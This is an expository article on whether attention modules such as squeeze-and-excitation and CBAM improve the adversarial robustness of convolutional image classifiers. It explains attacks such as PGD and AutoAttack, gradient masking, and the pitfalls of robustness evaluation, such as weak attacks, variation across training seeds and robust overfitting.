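# Attention modules and the adversarial robustness of convolutional image classifiers

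## Attention modules and adversarial perturbations

An attention module is a small sub-network inside an image classifier. It computes weights from the classifier's intermediate features and multiplies the features by those weights, so that some features count for more in the final decision and others for less. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make the classifier mislabel it. Many papers claim that adding attention modules to a convolutional network makes it more robust to adversarial perturbations.

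The idea that attention modules might make a network more robust comes from human vision. People take in a scene through a series of partial glimpses and concentrate on what is important. A network that similarly gave large weights to the object's features and small weights to everything else might pass less of an attacker's noise to its later layers. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018) suggested something similar in *CBAM*, which introduced one of the standard attention modules. They compared heat maps of the image regions on which each network's predictions depended, found that networks with the module relied more on the target object, and conjectured that the accuracy gain came partly from "noise reduction of irrelevant clutters". They were referring to ordinary clutter, such as a busy background, rather than noise computed to fool the network. Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021) say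 in *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* that they were the first to test whether the benefit extends to such noise for a module that weights both channels and positions.

### Feature maps, channels and residual blocks

A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with large values wherever the input contains the pattern that the filter detects. The layer's channels are stacked into a feature map, an array of $C \times H \times W$ numbers for $C$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$. Each feature map is the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces one score per class.

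The usual test bed is the residual network, or ResNet; the number in a name such as ResNet-50 is its number of layers. A ResNet consists of blocks. In each block, a shortcut carries the input $x$ forward, a branch of two or three convolutions computes a correction $F(x)$, and the block outputs the sum $x + F(x)$. Attention modules usually sit on the branch, before the addition, so they can change only the correction. A weight of zero on a channel removes the block's correction to that channel, but the channel's existing content still passes along the shortcut.

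### Squeeze-and-excitation

The standard block for channel attention, which gives each channel one weight, is squeeze-and-excitation (SE). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. The weight, or gate, comes out of a short computation that begins with the average of each channel $u_c$ over all positions (the "squeeze"):

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} u_c(i,j)$$

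Two small layers then turn the $C$ averages into $C$ gates (the "excitation"):

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big)$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the $C$ averages to $C/r$ numbers, the ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to $C$ numbers. The sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps each of these to a value between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies every value in channel $c$ by that channel's gate $s_c$, giving $\tilde{x}_c = s_c u_c$.

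For example, a feature map might have two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, with $r = 2$, so that the hidden layer has a single unit. The first channel holds the values 4, 2, 2 and 0, with an average of 2, and the second holds 1, 1, 0 and 2, with an average of 1. If the trained weights are 1 and −0.5 for the first layer and 1 and −1 for the second, the hidden unit equals 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The second layer then outputs 1.5 and −1.5, which the sigmoid turns into gates of about 0.82 and 0.18. After rescaling, the first channel holds roughly 3.3, 1.6, 1.6 and 0, and the second 0.18, 0.18, 0 and 0.36. For another image, with averages of 1 and 2, the hidden unit would be 0 and both gates would be 0.5. The gates therefore depend on the image, and anything that shifts the channel averages, including adversarial noise, can also shift the gates.

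Because the sigmoid treats each gate separately, several channels can have high gates at once. The choice of activation also affects accuracy. When Hu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, the error of their ResNet-50 rose to 23.47%, slightly above the 23.30% of the network without SE.

The two matrices together have $2C^2/r$ parameters, so a larger reduction ratio $r$ makes the block smaller. At the default $r = 16$, SE adds almost no computation and about 2.5 million parameters to ResNet-50, which has roughly 25 million. Most of the added parameters are in the last stage, which has the most channels. Accuracy on ordinary images changes little over a wide range of ratios. Hu and colleagues measured errors of 22.29% at $r = 2$, 22.28% at $r = 16$ and 22.72% at $r = 32$, although the network at $r = 2$ had 45.7 million parameters.

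### CBAM, ECA and self-attention

CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, applies channel attention and then spatial attention, which gives each position in the feature map one weight. The channel half differs from SE in one respect. Besides the average of each channel it also takes the maximum, passes both through the same two layers (the MLP in the formula), and adds the results before the sigmoid:

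$$M_c(F) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AvgPool}(F)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{MaxPool}(F))\big)$$

The argument for the maximum is that an average blurs a feature that is strong in one spot and absent elsewhere. For the spatial half, let $F'$ be the feature map after the channel gates. At each position the module takes the average and the maximum across all channels, which gives two grids of size $H \times W$. A convolution with a 7 × 7 filter merges them into one grid, and a sigmoid turns that grid into weights:

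$$M_s(F') = \sigma\big(f^{7\times 7}([\mathrm{AvgPool}(F');\,\mathrm{MaxPool}(F')])\big)$$

The module multiplies every channel by this one map. Woo and colleagues also tried the two halves in the opposite order and in parallel, but applying channel attention first gave slightly lower error than either alternative.

Efficient channel attention (ECA) keeps the channel averages of SE but replaces the two layers with a one-dimensional convolution, so that each gate depends on only $k$ neighbouring averages. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) gives $k$ as the odd number nearest to $(\log_2 C + 1)/2$, where $C$ is the number of channels, so $k$ is five for 256 channels. Self-attention, the mechanism of transformer networks, mixes features instead of scaling them as SE does. It replaces the feature at each position with a weighted sum of the features at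 all positions, and computes the weights from how well each pair of positions matches.

SE, CBAM and ECA all replace the features $F$ with $W \odot F$, where $W$ is the array of weights and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This changes the features by $(W - 1) \odot F$. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, treat this change as a perturbation and examine its effect on the classification margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A module can emphasise a feature without increasing this margin. They placed a single CBAM in one of the four stages of a ResNet-18 and compared the actual change in margin with the change predicted by a linear approximation. In the last stage the two agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00. In the first stage the correlation was −0.04, because the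 change passes through so many later layers that its local direction gives almost no indication of its effect on the decision.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. A perturbation $\delta$ is adversarial if the network classifies $x$ correctly and $x + \delta$ incorrectly, and if $\delta$ stays within a stated limit. Some limit is necessary, since an attacker who could change an image at will could simply paste in a different object. The commonest limit is an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which caps the largest change to any single value:

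$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A typical budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses it throughout. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. At this budget, an attacker may change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, each by up to about 3% of the range. The noise can therefore cover both the object and the background, and spatial attention that suppresses the background does not remove the noise on the object.

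Researchers also state what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has complete access to the network, including its architecture, parameters, training method and training data. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and use it to change the image so that the loss increases, in one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in many (projected gradient descent, PGD). In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see the parameters. The attacker can instead query the network and use its outputs to find a perturbation, or compute a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

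Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and perturbation budget, so the figure means little unless both are reported.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network to make its average loss $L$ small on unperturbed images. Nothing in that objective concerns the neighbourhood of each image, and a network can be right at $x$ and wrong a very short distance away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to minimise the worst loss within the budget instead:

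$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch of images, the algorithm holds the parameters fixed and runs an attack, commonly ten steps of PGD on CIFAR images. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and updates the parameters as if these images were ordinary training data. The inner problem has no exact solution for a deep network, so the method has no proof of robustness. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that PGD, when restarted from many random points, kept arriving at different perturbations with very similar loss. This suggested that much worse perturbations are hard to find with gradients.

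Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% under transfer attacks. The gap gives some idea of how much knowing the network helps an attacker. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. SE blocks add capacity too, increasing a ResNet-50's parameter count by about 10%, so researchers who attribute a gain in robustness to the gates have to rule out that extra parameters of any other kind would have produced the same gain.

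Two variants of adversarial training recur in the experiments. TRADES starts from a decomposition by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*: robust error is the sum of the natural error, on images that the network gets wrong anyway, and the boundary error, on images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. The loss has one term for each. In the form that *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives for classifiers with many classes, it is

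$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted class probabilities move when the image does. The weight $\beta$ sets how much ordinary accuracy the trainer will give up for stability, and the usual value on CIFAR-10 is 6.

Zou, Wang and colleagues point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that adversarial examples are defined only for images the network already classifies correctly, yet adversarial training perturbs all images the same way. MART addresses this by adding a term to the loss that, according to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), prioritizes the misclassified images. Neither TRADES nor MART changes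 the architecture, so an experimenter can combine either with any attention module.

### What the modules were built for

SE and CBAM were designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. SE networks won the 2017 ImageNet classification competition with a top-5 error of 2.251%, against 2.991% for the previous year's winner. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Woo and colleagues, who retrained all the networks in their comparison, reported a top-1 error for ResNet-50 of 24.56% without attention, 23.14% with SE and 22.66% with CBAM. Hu and colleagues had found a similar drop with SE, from 24.80% to 23.29%.

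These figures are now dated, and even at the time the gain varied with the network. CBAM reduced the error of ResNet-18 only from 29.60% to 29.27%, and SE and CBAM performed about equally well on ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50 with grouped convolutions. The gain can disappear on smaller images. In Puhan and Priya's CIFAR-100 experiments, adding CBAM to every block raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 77.82% but lowered that of ResNet-18 from 76.88% to 76.19%.

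Even a dependable gain in accuracy would be weak evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates from one interval of length $\varepsilon$ to the next. The best possible classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can flip every answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Real images are not arranged like this, but the example shows that a module that helps without attacks does not necessarily help against them.

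### Three separate questions

"Does attention improve robustness?" can mean at least three different questions, which the literature often conflates. The experiments needed to answer them differ in how the network is trained and what the module is for.

One way to test whether a module improves robustness after standard training is to train two networks, identical except for the module, on unperturbed images and then attack both. Agrawal and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 with and without CBAM. Under white-box attack, the network with CBAM did worse on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100. Standard training gives little robustness, so even a clear difference may only mean that one network fails under a slightly stronger attack than the other.

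Other studies test whether the module helps under adversarial training, where the gates learn from perturbed images along with the rest of the network and the baseline network is already somewhat robust. Huang and colleagues, who trained and evaluated more than 1,200 networks in a study of architecture, found that inserting SE in the usual way lowers robust accuracy in this setting, though the same block reliably raises accuracy on unperturbed images after standard training. They suspect that the gates suppress or amplify channels too strongly, and they recovered the benefit by adding an extra skip connection around the block. A module's effect can thus reverse with the training method, so results from standard training can't be assumed to hold under adversarial training.

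The remaining version concerns modules designed as defences. Some, such as CAS and CIFS, identify channels carrying features that an attacker can easily manipulate and suppress them separately for each image. FSR, a later design, tries to repair such features on the grounds that they still hold useful information. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a recent module, A3, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Like SE, A3 averages each channel and passes the averages through a learned layer. It uses the result to compute a mask over the channels, then scales them down by amounts that depend on the mask. During training, a second copy of the features, scaled up where the first is scaled down, serves as a negative example, and two additional loss terms push the network's predictions away from it. Comparing a plain network with one that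 uses A3 therefore changes both the architecture and the training objective. If robust accuracy rises, either the gates or the new loss terms may be responsible, and further experiments with one of them removed are needed to tell which.

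## How robustness is measured, and how the measurement can mislead

All three versions of the question are answered by comparing robust accuracies, and the differences can be small. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network, because it is the share of images on which the attack fails. An attack may fail because no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer, or because it didn't find one that does.

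The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A successful attack proves that an image does not belong to this share, but a failed attack does not show that the image is robust, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

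Occasionally a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between these two figures, which are less than 0.7 points apart. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training, so researchers depend on attacks to measure robustness in that setting.

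### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the image $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this product is largest when every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes exactly this move:

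$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss of a real network curves, so the best direction at $x$ may be a poor one a short distance away. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that the inventors of FGSM proposed it to show how linear neural networks are, not as a strong test of robustness. Many defences withstand FGSM almost perfectly but fail against other attacks.

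Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every small step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge and keeps all values between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel value might start at 0.500, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Three steps in the same direction take it to 0.530. A fourth would take it to 0.540, which the projection cuts back to 0.531. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the value to 0.521. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and running it from several starting points makes it stronger. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

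### Budgets and step sizes

Some papers give the budget in 255ths, the steps in which image files store colour, and others as a fraction of the full range. The usual CIFAR budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ equals 51/255, more than six times as much. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise of this size makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. A network that appears to keep most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.2 was therefore probably tested with a weak attack.

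An experimenter can accidentally weaken an attack by giving it too few steps. With $\alpha = 0.01$, PGD needs at least 20 steps to move a pixel value by 0.2, and five steps move it by at most 0.05. An experimenter who reports a five-step run as an attack at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ has therefore tested a budget of 0.05 or less, not counting any random displacement at the start.

An attack must reach the edge of the budget, but it may still not have converged when it does. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, and they mention cases that needed a million. They test for convergence by doubling the number of steps. If accuracy falls further, the attack had not converged. If PGD converges more slowly on a network with an attention module than on one without, stopping both attacks after 20 steps favours the module.

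Taking more steps does not make up for a badly chosen step size, however. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, often well below the highest value it could reach. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

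### The choice of loss

PGD normally increases the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that most classifiers minimise in training. This loss depends on the probabilities that the network computes from its raw class scores, or logits, $z$. As the probability $p_y$ of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the loss approaches zero. The computer eventually rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the image.

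A network can reach this state without being any more robust. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct, the correct class has a probability of about 0.67 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but the other two classes now have probabilities of about $10^{-44}$ or less, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

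The Carlini–Wagner loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. In the example it is −1. Rescaling changes it to −100, but it still has a gradient. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks also differ from PGD in that they look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They do this by maximising the loss minus $\lambda$ times the perturbation's size and searching over $\lambda$. Many later papers combine Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD's fixed budget.

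Because the size of the Carlini–Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits, extreme rescaling could mislead it as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide this loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, written $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

This difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −0.5 in the example, both before and after rescaling. In tests on 43 defended networks with the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%. Changing the loss thus lowered accuracy several times more than improving the steps did.

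### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on researchers tuning an attack to each defence. The first attack runs APGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. The second runs APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one wrong class, and repeats this for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version is usually more effective than the untargeted one, and gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

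The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary with another class. It also uses gradients, but differently from APGD, so it can succeed on images where APGD fails. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so unhelpful gradients do not affect it. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging by the network's scores, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on colour images.

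The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.031. The networks come from the papers that introduced PGD adversarial training and TRADES, and from two 2019 defence papers, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Wang and Zhang. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
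|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |

APGD with cross-entropy hardly lowers the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network, because the network's logits are so large that nearly every entry of the gradient is zero. The other three attacks succeed. Atzmon and colleagues did not have this problem in their own evaluation, and the robust accuracy they reported was only three points too high. Wang and Zhang's network originally appeared over 11 points more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it is almost 15 points less robust. Upper bounds on robust accuracy can therefore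 rank two networks in the wrong order if one bound is much looser than the other.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the original researchers had obtained by running PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

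### The worst case for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the lowest of the four accuracies. Suppose that one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but only images 7 to 10 survive both, so the accuracy is 40%. In symbols, let $c_a(i)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then, for $n$ images,

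$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(i)$$

The left side takes the worst case for each image. It is the fairer measure because a real attacker can choose a different method for each image, but it is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In Wang and Zhang's case, accuracy was 31.19% under FAB alone and 29.35% under all four attacks together.

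The single number also avoids a common confusion. Papers often report that one network does better under FGSM and another under PGD, as if these were separate kinds of robustness. Both attacks search the same set of perturbations, and an adversarial perturbation that either attack finds counts against the network. Carlini and colleagues consider such comparisons useless, especially when one of the attacks is weak.

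### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were in some way unusable, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the two remaining defences was the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the attacks did not reduce its claimed robustness. The other was a closely related method.

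Saturation is one cause, and it is relevant to attention modules because their gates usually end in a sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope, $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, is 0.25 at $a = 0$ but only about 0.00005 at $a = 10$, so an attacker gets almost no information from the gradient about how to close a gate that is almost fully open. The small slope is accurate for tiny changes but does not show what a larger change could do. However, a saturated gate does not necessarily block the whole gradient. If the gate is near 1, the gradient still reaches the features that the gate multiplies, and in a residual network the shortcut carries gradients around the branch.

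Hard selection breaks the gradient more thoroughly. The k-winners-take-all activation, for example, keeps only a layer's largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when a different set of values is largest. The gradient describes the function between these jumps but does not show where they are. Rounding has a similar effect. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere.

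The designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, using an attack they built for the encoded images. Athalye and colleagues ran the true encoding forwards but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when computing gradients. This technique, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what the same kind of adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The masking had damaged the training as well as the test, since the network had learned from the perturbations of an attack that didn't work properly.

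Randomness is the other common cause. If a network adds noise or drops features at random, a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The standard remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the randomness:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Stochastic activation pruning, another of the seven, randomly sets features to zero with probabilities that depend on their size. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues used a many-step attack, averaged ten gradients at each step, and corrected a numerical instability. This reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

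### Warning signs

A working white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as far as a black-box attack does, because a white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows and more. If a transfer attack or a query attack lowers accuracy further than PGD does, then PGD has missed some adversarial perturbations. Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it. In its designers' own tests, examples computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, whereas the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. For a defence that adds layers to an ordinary network, Carlini and colleagues recommend computing the transferred examples on the ordinary network. For an attention module, that means the same network without the module, which a careful comparison has to train anyway.

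A result is equally suspicious if FGSM does more damage than PGD at the same budget, since an attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list three further warning signs: random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not, a larger budget does not increase the attack's success, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time.

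If accuracy keeps falling as the number of attack steps grows, this suggests an unfinished attack rather than gradient masking, but the reported accuracy is still too high. A large gain under PGD that shrinks under AutoAttack also suggests that robustness was overestimated. Some drop is normal. AutoAttack gave accuracies about three points below the published results for the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES. Wang and Zhang's network dropped by 29 points, which eliminated its entire advantage.

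Its results also show the limits of such checks. Square Attack left accuracy at 64.22%, higher than the 59.09% left by APGD with cross-entropy, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers nonetheless began to treat a clean result on all five as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. They studied defences that inject noise and concluded that the five signs cannot serve as a conclusive test.

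### What fixed attacks miss

AutoAttack uses fixed settings, which may not work against a new defence. Its gradient-based parts run for 100 steps, and its one gradient-free part makes 5,000 queries, whereas Carlini and colleagues regard more than 100,000 as not unusual for a black-box attack. For randomised networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and dropped FAB, because the points it finds lie so close to the boundary that they may no longer be misclassified after a new random draw. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

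The stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. There is no standard formula for designing one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks that the defences' designers called adaptive. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended network. In many of the earlier evaluations, the designers had reused an attack that broke an older defence without considering what the new defence required.

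Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They differentiated through the whole defence where possible, concentrated on its one or two decisive components, and chose a loss for which a higher value means the image is closer to misclassification. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. For an attention module, differentiating through the whole defence means accounting for how the gates respond to the perturbation, rather than treating them as constants.

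RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, accommodates both kinds of test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which used the leaderboard as a test bed, describes it as listing more than 120 defences, each with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy. Readers can therefore see whether a later attack has reduced a defence's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure.

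By 2026 AutoAttack had become the default for deterministic classifiers. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, call it the "community-standard" attack and use it at 8/255 for all their robust accuracies. Unusual architectures need more tests. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a network of coupled oscillators that starts from random states. They used the randomised version of AutoAttack with 20 gradient samples, PGD with 10 to 100 steps and five restarts, Square Attack, and transfer from a ResNet-50. The transfer test is the least demanding of these, because the recommended source model is one as similar as possible to the target, and a ResNet has no oscillators. A new attention module with random or hard selection would need at least the same range of tests,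 plus an adaptive attack.

### Differences below one point

Even a perfect attack would measure the robustness of only one trained network. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting parameters and the random order of the training images, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce networks with different robust accuracies. Habibi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network five times and obtained an average of 76.63% with a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

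If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.76 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.07 points ($0.76 \times \sqrt{2}$). A gain of half a point from adding a module could then easily be due to chance. With five runs of each network, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.48 points, so a gain of one point is about two standard deviations and would be some evidence of a real effect. These figures are only a guide, since Habibi and colleagues did not use adversarial training, and the spread may differ for adversarially trained networks.

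Repeated training runs take a lot of compute, and many papers omit them. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting for this reason, and acknowledge that their results may vary as a result. They tested a wide range of curvatures for the activation function, so neighbouring results provide some check on each other, which is not possible when comparing a single network with an attention module to a single network without one.

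Measured robust accuracy also depends on which images are tested. When it is near 50%, its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on a sample of 1,000. Testing both networks on the same images removes part of this error from the difference between their accuracies.

The result also depends on when training stops. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls late in adversarial training, while the network keeps improving on the perturbed images it trains on. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes this, like ordinary overfitting, to excessive memorisation of particular training patterns. He finds the same behaviour in catastrophic overfitting, a failure of training with single-step attacks in which the network learns shortcuts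 that only make it appear robust. In one of his examples with a budget of 16/255, catastrophic overfitting began at the ninth pass through the training data.

Robust overfitting can create or conceal a small difference between two architectures. Suppose two networks both peak at 50% robust accuracy, but by the end of training the one with an attention module has fallen to 48% and the one without to 47%. The module appears to add one point if the final networks are compared, but nothing if they are compared at their peaks. It may have slowed the overfitting, which could be useful, but stopping earlier would have achieved as much. Using the test images to choose when to stop also introduces a bias, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing the stopping point on separate validation images, and they can report the accuracy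 both there and at the end of training.

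## Why a learned gate could help or harm

An attention module could raise or lower robust accuracy. Its gates can suppress features that an attacker can easily manipulate, which should help. But the module computes those gates from the attacked image, so the attacker can manipulate the gates as well.

### Robust and non-robust features

The case for suppression draws on a theory of why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

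$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

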